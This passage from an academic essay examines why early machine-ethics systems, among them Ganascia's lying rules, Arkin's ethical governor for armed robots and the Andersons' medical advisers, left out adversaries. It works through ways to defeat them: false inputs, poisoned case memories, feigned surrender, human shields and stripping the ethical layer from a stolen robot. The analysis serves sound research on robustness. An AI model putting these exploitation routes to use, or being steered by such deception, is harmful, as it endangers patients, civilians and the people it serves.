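$$\text{undeserving}(L)\ \leftarrow\ \text{worst}(\text{truth to }L,\ C)\ \text{ and }\ \text{worse}(C,\ \text{lie to }L).$$

A listener is undeserving if the worst consequence of telling him the truth is worse than lying to him. Murder is worse than lying, so the householder lies in every solution.

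If the murderer instead hides his sword and introduces himself as the friend's brother, the householder has no reason to connect the truth with a murder, so that fact is no longer in the program. Ganascia does not try this case, but his rules determine the outcome. In Constant's version, the program can no longer prove that the listener is undeserving. By negation as failure it treats him as deserving, and the householder tells him where the friend is. The Aristotelian householder also tells the truth, because lying is still bad and the truth no longer leads to anything worse in the program. The Kantian householder would have told the truth anyway. All three versions therefore reveal the friend's location to a disguised murderer, although they disagree when his intent is known.

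Someone can also use the trick in reverse, by convincing a householder who follows Constant's rule that a visiting doctor is a murderer. The householder will then lie to the doctor.

Ganascia did consider what agents know. He requires ethical agents to have "an adequate knowledge of the world", and concludes that science contributes to ethics. He also mentions a householder who has no need to lie because he doesn't know where the friend is hiding. Ganascia therefore varies what the householder knows about the friend, but not what the householder knows about the person asking.

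This was reasonable for Ganascia's main purpose. In *Modeling Ethical Rules of Lying with Answer Set Programming*, the journal article on the same work, he says that formalising the theories clarifies their assumptions and makes it possible to work out their consequences automatically. Comparing Kant with Constant requires a murderer whom everybody recognises. But Ganascia also hoped that the rules would help people design discreet software assistants, which may have to lie to protect their owners' privacy. In *Toward Common Sense Ethic for Discreet Agents*, he illustrates the need with an automated secretary that rang its owner at 3 a.m. to report that his 10 o'clock flight was late. Nobody had tricked the secretary, but an assistant that guards secrets will meet people who want them, and few of those people will reveal that they don't deserve the truth.

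A cautious designer might reverse the default, so that the householder lies to anyone who can't prove that he is harmless. Honest callers would suffer, much as honest users did with the most suspicious version of Briggs's robot. The householder could instead weigh probabilities. If betraying the friend is, say, 1,000 times as bad as lying to an honest caller, he should lie whenever the chance that a caller is a murderer exceeds about one in 1,000. This is easy to judge while murderers carry drawn swords, but once they learn to hide the swords, he has only the overall share of murderers among callers to go on. If that share is one in 5,000, he should tell everyone the truth, which betrays his friend to every murderer who asks.

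### Counterexamples and false records

Philosophers could fairly say that they test theories hard. They look for counterexamples, which are cases chosen because a theory gives the wrong answer in them. An adversary also chooses inputs that cause failure, but philosophers and adversaries differ in what they are free to choose.

In the notation used earlier for average and worst error, a philosopher searches through situations $s$ and describes each of them truthfully, which amounts to looking for

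$$\max_{s}\ \ell(f(s),\,y(s)).$$

An adversary who lies leaves the situation unchanged and searches the records he can show the machine for the one that produces the worst error, $R_{\text{worst}}(s)$.

A machine with perfect ethics decides correctly whenever the description it receives is true, so $f(s)=y(s)$ for every $s$, and the philosopher searching for errors finds none. But an adversary can make situation $s$ look exactly like another situation, $s'$, that calls for a different decision. In Ganascia's case, $s$ is a murderer at the house and $s'$ is an anxious brother. The machine receives $s'$ and decides $y(s')$, which is wrong in $s$, so the error is 1. Better ethics cannot prevent this, and it makes the deception more reliable, because the liar can predict what a perfectly ethical machine will do with his story.

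Counterexamples would be more useful against an adversary who exploits a machine's known principles without telling a lie, like the relative who coaxed a patient into refusing several tablets one at a time. Every record in that case is true, so it is among the cases a philosopher would search, and a good ethicist might well have thought of it.

### Philosophers who considered opponents

Training in moral philosophy alone doesn't make people forget adversaries, since some philosophers plainly considered them in their own work. Timmermann quotes the eighteenth-century theologian Johann David Michaelis on the murderer at the door: "Tell the truth. He will think it a lie!" Michaelis assumed the murderer would expect the householder to lie.

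Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, reasons about an opponent who may know the rule and adjust to it. In her version of Kant's murderer at the door, the murderer hides his purpose, because he can hope to get information by asking only if he supposes that the householder doesn't know who he is. She then applies Kant's test of whether a lie would still work if everybody told it in the same circumstances. If murderers announced themselves and everyone lied to them, they would perhaps stop believing the answers. But a murderer in disguise thinks that nobody has recognised him, so the lie would still work, even if householders declared their policy in advance.

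Yet Korsgaard asks whether the householder may lie to a caller he already knows is a deceiver, and leaves aside how he found out. Kant himself had raised some doubts about the facts. In the passage she quotes, the friend may have slipped out unnoticed, so that a lie sends the murderer off to meet him in the street. But this happens by bad luck, like benign novelty, and nobody arranges it to mislead the householder.

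Korsgaard also describes a more principled reason for postponing the question of adversaries. The political philosopher John Rawls divided the theory of justice into *ideal theory*, which assumes strict compliance, meaning that everyone will act justly, and *non-ideal theory*, which deals with matters such as punishment, war and unjust regimes. Korsgaard argues that Kant set a standard for an ideal world and told people to follow it in this one, and that morality needs special principles for dealing with evil. A machine ethicist who adopted an ideal theory would also have adopted its assumption of good behaviour, perhaps without noticing.

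Other parts of moral philosophy start with the problem of bad behaviour. Contractarians derive moral rules from what self-interested people would agree to, so they must account for people who take the benefits of an agreement and then break it. Thomas Hobbes warned in the seventeenth century that anyone who keeps promises where nobody else does makes himself prey to others. Philosophers later used game theory to calculate such risks, and Peter Danielson used it to study robots that met exploiters. Ganascia cites a 1955 work on game theory as a tool for moral philosophers, but he explains that his own goal is different, and he uses another tool.

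Computer ethics had been discussing hackers for years, but mainly to decide whether they did wrong. In 1992, for example, the computer scientist Eugene Spafford examined hackers' excuses for break-ins and rejected them. A writer can judge a break-in without working out what the hacker will try after the owner changes the password. Philosophers and engineers could therefore write about attackers at length and still treat each attack as a finished act.

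### Engineers who left opponents out

In a 2014 experiment by the roboticist Alan Winfield and colleagues, a robot that could prevent a fall into a hole used an internal simulation to predict what would happen next and decide when to step in. Winfield and colleagues explain the idea with a child who is absorbed in her phone and walking towards a hole in the pavement. A bystander who foresees the fall and prevents it has done something good as well as safe.

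A robot that leaves its position whenever someone seems to be heading for a hole is easy to lure away. A thief could send an accomplice towards the hole and take whatever the robot had been guarding. The experiment included no one who tried to exploit the robot in this way.

A moral philosopher's later comment on Winfield's robots fits this explanation well. She noted that the engineers had assumed an essentially consequentialist approach to ethics, one that judges acts by their results, and she granted that the robot could attend to one kind of moral consideration. In the passage that Winfield and colleagues quote, she examines the theory behind the rescue and doesn't ask whether anybody could fake an emergency. But the engineers had left that question out before she saw their work, so her training can't explain the omission.

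The comparison is imperfect. Winfield knew the philosophical literature on machine ethics, and his experiment belongs to a field that philosophers had helped to define. Briggs complicates the comparison in the opposite direction, since he came from research on robots that talk with people and did imagine an operator who changes his lies. In 2014, Bringsjord's group, which specialised in formal logic, tested a robot that guards a prisoner of war and must decide whether to answer an attack with violence. That scenario includes an attacker, but only to pose the dilemma.

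Engineers without a background in moral philosophy also left out adversaries, so that background was not necessary for the omission. Nor was it sufficient, since Korsgaard, Hobbes and Danielson all reasoned about opponents. Its influence is much easier to see in the choice of tests. Of the nine early systems that were tested, five were tested against expert judgment. A field made up only of engineers would probably have relied less on panels and dilemmas, and might instead have counted a robot's collisions in a crowded corridor. That test would also have lacked an adversary, unless the engineers had some further reason to include one.

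## Explanation two: symbolic systems in controlled settings

Machine ethicists before 2015 may have left out adversaries because their machines looked hard to attack, or because nobody hostile could get near them. Many of their programs followed explicit rules, which seem to leave an attacker little to exploit, and most were exposed only to trusted people and prepared cases. The two reasons are independent, since a rule-based robot can be used in war and a neural network may never leave the laboratory. We can therefore test each reason on machines to which it didn't apply. Both reasons are reconstructions, as nobody in the field appears to have explained the missing adversaries this way, although Charisi and colleagues supply much of the material when they discuss where symbolic methods work best.

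### Why explicit rules looked safe

Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a general logicist methodology for engineering ethically correct robots*, proposed that a robot should perform only those actions that it can prove permissible in a deontic logic chosen by people. If $C$ is the ethical code and $E$ the set of facts that the robot accepts, it performs action $a$ only when

$$C \cup E \vdash \text{permissible}(a),$$

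which means that the permissibility of $a$ follows logically from the code and the facts together. Suppose somebody orders such a robot to smother a patient. Flattery and repetition get him nowhere, because neither is a step in a proof.

Charisi and colleagues give further reasons for confidence. Designers choose a symbolic system's ethical theory before they deploy it, and the theory then stays the same, so engineers can verify the system in advance. Any setting the designers leave to the customer has a clear function, and engineers can check that it doesn't violate a more general principle. A machine learning system, by contrast, "virtually behaves as a black box" that is right most of the time for reasons nobody can state.

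They also write that an algorithm for machine ethics has to specify every scenario in which the machine may face an ethical decision. If designers could do that, any scenario an attacker chose would already be on their list. For example, a program that takes ten yes-or-no facts has only 1,024 possible inputs, and a computer can check the program's verdict on each one. The designers would then have covered all of an attacker's moves without thinking about attackers.

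The roboticist Ronald Arkin, who designed an ethical control system for armed robots, also thought simple logic could achieve a lot. He told Robohub that it "doesn't have to be deep" because so much is already explicit.

This is a good argument against an attacker who targets the reasoning, but it does not protect against one who puts false facts into $E$, as Briggs's lying operator and the dishonest user of W.D. did.

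A robot is more exposed to attack than an advice program because it gets many of its facts from sensors. Charisi and colleagues point out that engineers have many ways to turn continuous sensor readings into the discrete propositions that a logic needs, and that most real systems will use learned components at least for this step. A robot with a provably correct code may therefore depend on a black box to detect whether anybody is in the room, and an attacker can try to get around the code by fooling the camera.

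Some attacks work without giving the system false facts. Charisi and colleagues imagine children who learn that driverless cars slow down near them and make a game of it. The passengers are delayed and grow impatient, and eventually somebody may disable the safeguard. Charisi and colleagues class this as accidental manipulation because the children mean no harm, but a robber could also stop a car by stepping into the road, even if its sensors were working and its rule and facts were correct.

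### Learned systems without attackers

If attacks seemed unlikely because systems used explicit rules, we would expect researchers who built learned systems to have worried about attacks more. Two early systems allow only a small comparison.

In 2006 the philosopher Marcello Guarini trained a neural network on short descriptions of cases in which one person kills another or lets another die, together with a motive or a consequence. Each description was labelled acceptable or unacceptable, and Guarini then tested the network on new descriptions. He wanted to find out how far a system could classify moral cases without being given principles. This question concerns moral particularism, the view that moral judgment doesn't depend on general principles, and a successful attack on the network would not have answered it.

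In 2009 Ali Reza Honarvar and Nasser Ghasem-Aghaee added a memory of earlier cases to a common design for software agents, built around beliefs, desires and intentions. The agent was meant to judge a new situation by its resemblance to those cases, as casuists do in ethics. The survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues records no adaptive opponent and no trial with attackers for this system.

Yet such systems give an attacker an extra way in. Suppose that a care robot decides whether to alert a carer by taking the majority verdict of the three most similar cases in its memory, and that all three have the verdict "alert". Without changing any rule or deleting any true record, a hostile relative adds two invented cases, almost identical to the present one, with the verdict "no alert". These are now among the three nearest cases, so the vote is two to one against an alert and the robot does not alert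 the carer. Charisi and colleagues warn more generally that crafted case descriptions can lead a learning system to bad conclusions and slowly train it away from moral behaviour. Their warning appeared in 2017, after users had corrupted a public chatbot in this way.

The builders of two learned systems also left attackers out, so the supposed safety of rules can't be the whole reason. Two systems are limited evidence, though, and their builders may have picked up the habit from a field in which rules were common.

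### Taking the rules out

Someone who has possession of a machine can delete its rules instead of working around them or deceiving its sensors. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015), in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, imagine that NATO has equipped all its military robots with excellent ethical controls that run as programs on top of the operating system. A well-funded terrorist organisation steals one robot, discards those programs and uses the rest of the machine as it likes.

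Their remedy is an "ethical substrate", a layer between the robot's sensors and motors and all its higher-level programs. It must approve every action those programs plan. Ideally, it also checks every software change, such as a new module, before the change takes effect.

They show the benefit with a care robot whose patient is poor. One module, designed to give the robot empathy, makes it obligatory to take care of the patient's needs. Another reports that the patient needs money and that the robot has no legal way to earn any. The robot's general knowledge includes this chain:

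$$\text{care} \wedge \text{needs money} \Rightarrow \text{give money} \Rightarrow \text{have money} \Rightarrow (\text{sell drugs} \vee \text{other legal activity}).$$

The robot must sell drugs because it has no legal alternative. It also stores the fact that selling drugs is illegal, and its designers have forbidden illegal acts. Each module passes inspection on its own because neither contains a contradiction. When Govindarajulu and Bringsjord combined all the statements, a standard theorem prover found the conflict, so a substrate could reject or repair the offending module before the robot sold any drugs.

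The proof covers an accidental conflict between modules. It would not stop a person who convinced the robot that the drug was a licensed medicine, because the robot would then lack the premise that makes the sale illegal, and no contradiction would arise. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord note a related loophole in a longer version of the story: the empathy module might invent an equally addictive drug that existing law doesn't cover.

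They also claim that the substrate would make the thief's re-engineering "simply not possible". That seems too strong, because a rich organisation with the robot in its workshop could replace the operating system or the computer that runs it. CIO's *AI researcher says amoral robots pose a danger to humanity* reports a more defensible version of Bringsjord's view, that rules built into the operating system would be harder for a user or hacker to override.

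Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that the system their laboratory was helping to build did not meet the requirement. A fast, shallow layer checked each input first and called on the slower, more careful ethical reasoning only when the situation seemed ethically charged. An attacker would therefore target the shallow layer. It might well classify as harmless an order like the one Briggs's operator gave his robot, to "go straight" through a tower of cans. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord thought the arrangement satisfactory for near-term military use, until they could be given engineering control of the operating system.

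Their chapter appeared in 2015, so it can't count as attention to adversaries before that year, though it grew partly out of an earlier workshop in Vienna. It also doesn't fully model an adversary. The thief makes one move, the substrate blocks it, and the chapter doesn't consider what he would try next. But the two were committed to explicit rules and still thought a thief could easily get round them, which suggests that rules appeared safe only as long as nobody hostile had the machine.

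### Trusted users and prepared cases

Charisi and colleagues argue that top-down design works best when engineers fully understand a problem and its context and can specify both formally, which they say is normally the case in a controlled environment. They mean this as advice about when the method works, but it also suggests a reason to ignore opponents, since whoever controls an environment can usually keep them out.

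Robotics had long relied on this kind of control. Charisi and colleagues observe that the intelligent machines of the previous fifty years either worked in a segregated space or could not damage their surroundings. A fence around an industrial robot keeps out both thieves and careless visitors, so the designer of the robot's software doesn't need to model either. Charisi and colleagues note that driverless cars, however, operate outside segregated spaces and can damage their surroundings.

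Most of the ethical machines in the survey were even more isolated, because someone had to prepare their input by hand, often the same person who wanted the demonstration to succeed. An attacker would have had neither access nor a motive. This is the strongest form of the explanation, and it is hard to fault for programs that judged written cases.

However, "controlled setting" can describe two different situations. A hospital that deploys a medication robot on a locked ward has decided who may touch it. We can ask whether the lock is good enough and whether visiting relatives should be allowed to touch the robot. The makers of a prototype that nobody has deployed haven't judged relatives trustworthy, because they haven't yet had to consider who will have access to it.

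From what we know, the early systems were more like prototypes. Half had neither a test nor a proof, and some may never have been working programs, since the survey also included detailed designs. It would be misleading to say that the designers of such systems relied on a secure environment.

Either way, the explanation predicts that a machine ethicist designing for a place full of enemies would have modelled them. One early project provides a test.

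### Arkin's robots

In 2006 Arkin, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed a project to the US Army Research Office and, according to Communications of the ACM, received $300,000 over three years. He spent the first year on a survey of opinion, the second on design, and the third on a proof of concept. His final report, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), describes the aim as an artificial "conscience" that would keep an autonomous robot's use of lethal force within the laws of war and the rules of engagement. He hoped such robots might act more humanely than soldiers under great stress.

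The best-known part of the design is the *ethical governor*, which takes its name from the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It stands between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. Before a shot, it works through these steps:

1. The perception system assigns each possible target to a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and gives a degree of certainty. The target must pass a threshold that people set before the mission.
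2. The governor turns this information, along with maps and other intelligence, into logical statements such as "the target is within the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility".
3. It compares the statements with a list of prohibitions. One violation is enough to block the attack.
4. It checks whether any rule obliges the robot to attack. Without an obligation the robot holds its fire, even if nothing forbids the shot.
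5. It searches through weapons and release positions for the combination that does the least harm to people and buildings. If even this would do too much harm for a target of that importance, the governor blocks the attack.

The other three parts work before or after the governor. *Ethical behavioural control* builds the constraints into the software that generates actions, so that the robot proposes fewer unethical attacks. The *ethical adaptor* changes the robot's behaviour after something has gone wrong. In the prototype, a number representing guilt rises when a strike does more harm than the governor predicted, and as it passes set levels the robot loses the use of its weapons. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) presents a prototype of the third part, the *responsibility advisor*, which advises human operators before a mission so that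 somebody knowingly accepts responsibility for sending the robot out.

These arrangements do allow for some untrustworthy people on the robot's own side. Changing the stored laws of war requires "two-key" permission, a sensible precaution against a single corrupt or careless insider. Operators can override constraints, but the advisor is meant to make clear who is answerable. In the opinion survey, 59% of respondents thought an autonomous robot should be able to refuse an order it found unethical. Arkin reports that a typical respondent was a highly educated American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties, so the figure is weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

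The enemy gets much less attention. Arkin's group described two demonstrations in detail, both with a simulated unmanned aircraft. The ordinary control software attacked every enemy it identified, so any restraint had to come from the governor. In one, the aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The governor classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark and blocked the attack. In the other, a convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release position from which a 500-pound bomb would spare both buildings, although the people in the taxi might still die.

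Both cases include enemies, but their positions are fixed before the robot begins to reason, and none of them knows the robot's rules.

### Feigned surrender and human shields

A soldier who knows the governor's procedure could pretend to surrender. If a target that the robot has already identified surrenders, the procedure changes the target's status to noncombatant, holds fire and notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner. This is what the law requires when a surrender is sincere, but if the surrender is a trick, the robot has called its own side's soldiers into an ambush.

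The design has a partial defence because the governor recomputes its evidence in every cycle. If the perception system detects the false prisoner reaching for a weapon, the governor can withdraw his protection, but by then the soldiers who came to collect him may be within range. The laws of war forbid feigned surrender as perfidy, but that doesn't help the robot recognise it.

Using human shields requires no deception. The prototype graded a target's importance from 1 to 5, using hypothetical values. The robot could cause at most low collateral damage at level 2, medium damage at levels 3 and 4, and high damage at level 5. A commander who expects to be a level 2 target can protect himself by parking where any effective weapon would cause medium damage. If the other side raises him to level 4, he can move to a crowded market. If it raises him to level 5, the governor permits an attack that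 also kills the civilians he put in danger.

A hospital is a better refuge, because damage to it violates a prohibition at every level. Under the demonstration's prohibition, hospitals may "in no circumstances" be the object of attack, but under the actual law, a civilian hospital can lose its protection if fighters use it for acts harmful to the enemy and ignore a warning. The lawyers who drafted that exception had clearly thought about people who would abuse the rule. The constraints published with the demonstration don't include the exception, though the prototype contained other constraints that Arkin's group did not list.

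Holding fire near a hospital may still be right. A human soldier should often do the same, and an ethical principle doesn't become wrong because an enemy exploits it. The problem is that the governor evaluates each attack separately. If robots always spare fighters who stand among civilians, more fighters will stand among civilians, and the total danger to civilians may rise even though each decision was correct. To detect this effect, a designer has to model an enemy who learns from the robot's earlier decisions.

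An enemy could also exploit the adaptor by hiding his own side's civilians in a building that the robot has classified as empty. A strike would then do more harm than the governor predicted, the guilt level would rise, and the robot might lose its weapons. This is a reasonable precaution after an honest mistake, but it also gives the enemy a way to disarm the robot.

Critics of Arkin's project mostly raised a more basic objection. The roboticist Noel Sharkey doubted that a robot could reliably tell combatants from civilians, especially in wars where fighters wear no uniform. Arkin acknowledged that this ability was a major assumption of his research, but he believed it would ultimately be possible despite the fog of war. He also argued that a robot, unlike a frightened soldier, does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when unsure or move closer for a better view. If this turns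 out to be a mistake, the army loses a machine rather than a soldier.

That is a strong answer when the uncertainty is accidental. It also helps somewhat against feigned surrender, because an army could send the robot to search the prisoner and keep its soldiers back, although the published procedure uses soldiers. It doesn't help against human shields, because the robot may be entirely certain who is a fighter and who is a civilian, and the enemy's plan depends on that certainty.

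### A prototype for a war it never fought

Arkin designed for a setting full of opponents but did not model opponents who adapt, at least in the work his group described in detail. So expecting trusted users can't explain why he left them out.

Arkin's system was a prototype for a hostile setting, but the record shows no sign that anyone deployed it in one, so one could object that his robots never met an enemy either. Georgia Tech's *Ethical Guide for Robot Warriors in the Works* (May 2009) described the governor as "in the first stages" of development. In his final report that September, Arkin said that his team had finished designing, implementing and testing it, but the published demonstrations ran in simulation. Communications of the ACM reported that it was not clear when, "if ever", the Defense Department intended to use the system.

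The explanation therefore holds if we apply it to where a machine actually ran, regardless of where its designers imagined using it. The aircraft in Georgia was simulated, so nobody was going to shoot at it, but an army that had deployed the system would soon have encountered false surrenders. A grant of $300,000, part of which paid for an opinion survey, also left little money for trials with people playing the enemy.

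But a simulator is also the easiest place to try out an opponent. Arkin's group had already placed the convoy, the hospital and the taxi on the map. They could have let the convoy's commander see the table of permitted damage and choose where to park, then changed the table and let him choose again. The controlled setting explains why there were no real attackers, but not why the researchers didn't simulate one.

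## Explanation three: the machine as a cooperative moral agent

Machine ethicists may also have left out adversaries because they assumed that the machine would try to act well towards people, and that the people who wanted its help would deal honestly with it. Good behaviour by the machine was the field's goal, so researchers discussed it constantly. They had no reason to discuss people's honesty if the only misconduct they feared was the machine's. But a machine that tries to act well can still do harm if people deceive it.

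This explanation is also a reconstruction, though the founders' statements of purpose fit it well. Allen, Varner and Zinser warned in 2000 of "autonomous machines ignorantly or deliberately harming people", as quoted in the philosopher Peter Danielson's encyclopedia article *Artificial Morality*. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins quote a similar line from Anderson and Anderson, who thought it clear that machines would be capable of harming human beings. Both warnings are about machines harming people, and a designer who starts from that danger will tend to see the person beside the machine as a patient to protect or a client to advise.

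In the interview by Anderson and colleagues, Michael Anderson states the project's goal as "having machines behave ethically towards us". In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), a joint reply to critics, the Andersons argue that humans evolved to favour themselves and their own group, that designers can build machines without this bias, and that such machines could serve as role models for us. They also compare their approach favourably with the "consistently unethical behavior" of some people. In this reply, they treat such behaviour as a reason to build ethical machines, but do not conclude that some of those people would be using the machines. Both statements are retrospective, so they are weaker evidence of what the Andersons had in mind when they built their early systems.

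### What MedEthEx and EthEl took on trust

MedEthEx, the Andersons' medical adviser program, deals with whether a health care worker should accept a competent patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change his mind. This dilemma later divided GenEth's ethicists more than any other. The program scores three duties from −2 (serious violation) to +2 (full satisfaction): respect for autonomy, nonmaleficence (not causing harm) and beneficence (doing good).

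From several cases in which the right answer was clear, the program learned a general principle. If $n$ and $b$ are the scores for nonmaleficence and beneficence when the worker accepts the refusal, the principle is:

$$\text{challenge} \iff \text{not fully autonomous}\ \wedge\ (n \le -1\ \vee\ b = -2).$$

The rule is that the worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would violate nonmaleficence to any degree or severely violate beneficence. Susan Anderson finds this philosophically interesting because it supports W. D. Ross's view that harming someone is worse than failing to help them.

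As with W.D., a dishonest user can manipulate the program's advice. If a frightened, confused patient refuses treatment and the refusal will do him serious harm, so that $n$ is −2, the program should advise the worker to try again. But a worker who wants to avoid an argument can record the refusal as fully autonomous, and the program will then advise her to accept it, whatever the other scores are. Another worker, determined to treat a patient who has understood everything and still refused, can get the opposite advice by recording the refusal as not autonomous and entering −1 for $n$.

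Susan Anderson's description of the method mentions no step for checking the entries against the patient's notes or a colleague's opinion, and the dilemma as she tells it gives no reason for one. Her health care worker doesn't want to upset the patient but worries about why he is refusing. The worker is therefore conscientious from the start, and her only difficulty is working out what is right.

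EthEl applies the same conflict to a machine that oversees medication. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan use it to show why a merely safe machine isn't enough, because such a machine would insist on every dose and ignore the patient's right to refuse. EthEl weighs the refusal against the harm. The patient can mislead it, as can the overseer who supplies its figures. If the patient pockets the tablet and says he has swallowed it, EthEl doesn't register a refusal and so has none to weigh against the harm.

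The Andersons' later care robot has a duty to follow a doctor's instructions faithfully, which they apply to the case of an elderly man who wants a fourth glass of wine. The doctor has told the robot to contact her if the man drinks more than a set amount within a set period, so the robot contacts her and doesn't bring the wine. This is sensible if the doctor is who she claims to be and the man asks openly. But anyone who can pass for the doctor can give the robot a new duty, and the man can claim that the fourth glass is for a visitor.

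### Bad users who tell the truth

Some people did expect moral machines to deal with wrongdoers. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins list preventing immoral use among the field's reasons for its work, but they give little evidence that this reason was common. They quote people in the field on other reasons, such as Matthias Scheutz on preventing harm and James Gips on robots that might live as moral saints, but for preventing immoral use they name only the film *Robot & Frank* and no machine ethicist. The one scholarly work they cite in that discussion, by Miller and colleagues in 2017, supports their objection to the idea.

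Some researchers had already considered that a robot's operator might order something wrong. Briggs thought a robot's ethics mattered most in that case, and Arkin wanted military robots to be able to refuse unethical orders.

One of van Wynsberghe and Robbins's counterexamples is a car that won't start if its breathalyser detects alcohol. A woman who has been drinking at home tries to escape a violent partner, but the car won't start. Formosa and Ryan reply that a machine that could weigh the circumstances would surely do better than one that couldn't.

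That is right about this woman, but a drunk man who just wants to drive home can tell the car the same story. Suppose that one drunk driver in 500 is really escaping violence, and that one in 50 of the others would lie about it. The liars then outnumber the victims by about ten to one. A plain breathalyser can't be deceived by a story, although a sober friend can blow into it. Letting the car consider reasons would also give drivers a new way to deceive it. That might still be worth doing to save the woman, but nobody can judge without an estimate of how many people would lie.

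Poulsen and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether preventing immoral use is a good aim. Adam Poulsen would never make a breathalyser a moral agent, because it could face a dilemma in which either choice does harm. Erica Neely calls the aim "a pretty bad reason" for building moral machines. She points out that people can drop heavy objects out of windows, and we don't respond by making every object light. She thinks a robot's duties depend on its function. A care robot should probably refuse to fetch a fourth glass of wine, but a robot that serves as a second pair of hands should fetch it, just as a mechanical grabber works the same whether its owner is reaching for heroin or a sock.

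Alan Winfield is the only contributor who mentions trickery in the replies on immoral use. He warns that people may "game" a moral machine or hack it. Hacking is especially dangerous, he says, when a few lines of code contain all the machine's ethical rules, as he had found in an experiment.

The bad users in this debate are mostly candid. The burglar in the film asks for help with burglary, and the man who wants more wine asks for it. The authors argue about whether the machine should refuse, but they assume it knows what the user is up to. They expect some users to have bad aims without considering that those users might deceive the machine.

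Van Wynsberghe and Robbins nearly state the assumption when they say that most of us expect a random person not to harm us intentionally. Neely asks why we shouldn't expect the same of a random machine. That expectation about people is reasonable, but those who seek out a robot with a supply of opiates are not a random sample.

### Robots that play against cheats

Cheating was the central problem in a separate line of research based on game theory. In his 1992 book *Artificial Morality*, Danielson builds "moral robots", which are short programs, and has them compete with amoral ones in a tournament of games. He wanted to find out whether a rational agent has reason to be moral even if it starts with no moral commitments, so he had to include competitors that would exploit it.

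His main game was the prisoner's dilemma. In the usual story, a sheriff holds two suspects in separate cells. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets a long sentence. If both confess, both get medium sentences, and if neither does, both get short ones. Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, scores going free as 3, a short sentence as 2, a medium one as 1 and a long one as 0. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other suspect, and confessing as defecting. Whatever the other suspect does, defecting scores one point more than cooperating, yet both suspects score more if both cooperate than if both defect.

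The political scientist Robert Axelrod had already run two tournaments in which experts submitted programs to play this game repeatedly. *Tit for tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move, won both. Over ten rounds with Philipps's scores, a constant defector beats tit for tat by 12 to 9, but two tit-for-tat players earn 20 each. Danielson spent the "better part of a weekend" on a strategy he was sure would defeat tit for tat, but it failed.

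Danielson did not consider tit for tat moral, because it cooperates only for the sake of later rounds. He wanted agents that would cooperate in a single game with no future reward. To make this possible, he let each player know the other's strategy before choosing a move. An *unconditional cooperator* cooperates with everybody, and a *defector* with nobody. A *conditional cooperator*, an idea from Danielson's former doctoral supervisor David Gauthier, cooperates only with players that will cooperate in return. Their scores in a single game are:

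| Player | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against a defector | Against a conditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Defector | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Conditional cooperator | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The defector exploits only the unconditional cooperator, which scores 0 when they meet. A conditional cooperator recognises the defector and defects as well.

Even so, conditional cooperation doesn't always pay. In a large population whose members meet at random, let $u$ be the share of unconditional cooperators and $c$ the share of conditional ones. Adding up the rows of the table gives these average scores:

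$$\text{defector: } 1+2u, \qquad \text{conditional cooperator: } 1+u+c.$$

Conditional cooperators therefore do better than defectors only if they outnumber the unconditional cooperators. If 40% of players are unconditional cooperators and the rest are divided equally between the other two types, defectors average 1.8 and conditional cooperators 1.7. The unconditional cooperators keep the defectors' scores high, and the conditional cooperators help the defectors indirectly by cooperating with the unconditional cooperators.

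Danielson asked why a rational agent should cooperate with somebody who will cooperate regardless. He introduced the *reciprocal cooperator*, which exploits unconditional cooperators and cooperates only with players whose own cooperation depends on it. Philipps compares it to a merchant who charges a fair price only to customers who bargain. If reciprocal cooperators replace the conditional cooperators in the example, they average 2.1 and the defectors still average 1.8, but the unconditional cooperators fall from 1.4 to 0.8. When successful strategies spread and unsuccessful ones die out, the unconditional cooperators disappear, and the defectors then have nobody left to exploit.

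Gauthier called the reciprocal cooperator a "moral monster". Philipps thought the attempt to derive morality from rationality failed as soon as real people replaced the players, because similar reasoning would justify expelling asylum seekers to deprive neo-Nazis of their targets.

Danielson modelled adversaries, because his players choose their moves in response to one another's strategies, but they cannot lie about those strategies. His tournament covers the adversary who exploits a machine's known principles, such as the relative who coaxes a patient into refusing one tablet at a time, but not the relative who enters a false figure.

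A little disguise can make a large difference. Take a population of conditional cooperators and defectors only, and suppose that conditional cooperators always recognise one another but mistake a defector for a cooperator with probability $q$. Conditional cooperators now average $1+c-q(1-c)$ and defectors average $1+2qc$, so cooperation pays only if

$$q < \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If half the population are conditional cooperators, the defectors do better once their disguises work more than one time in three. If only a tenth are, the defectors do equally well at a success rate of one in eleven.

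### False promises

In the early 2010s, The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira and colleagues studied agents that cannot directly read one another's strategies. They simulated populations in which agents could recognise intentions (infer what another agent is about to do from evidence such as its past moves), make commitments before a game or apologise after a defection. Each of these abilities, alone or in combination, made cooperation more likely to emerge.

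Agents can exploit commitments by promising to cooperate and then defecting. The compensation needed to deter them can be calculated from Philipps's scores. Suppose the agent proposing an agreement loses 0.2 points to arrange it, and anybody who accepts and then defects must give the proposer $d$ points in compensation. A false promise earns $3-d$ points, compared with 2 for keeping the promise, so lying scores higher unless $d$ is at least 1. The cheated proposer gets $d-0.2$ points, which at least matches the 1 point from mutual defection if $d$ is at least 1.2.

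If compensation is 1.5, the liar ends up with 1.5 and the proposer with 1.3, so the liar would have done better to keep the promise and the proposer has lost nothing by trusting. If compensation is 0.5, the liar gets 2.5 and the proposer only 0.3. These payoffs are illustrative, but they suggest a defence that the medication robot lacked. A care home could make relatives sign for the figures they enter and hold them liable for false ones. The robot would not need to detect a lie when it was told, as long as an investigator could prove it afterwards.

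### Why the builders made little use of this work

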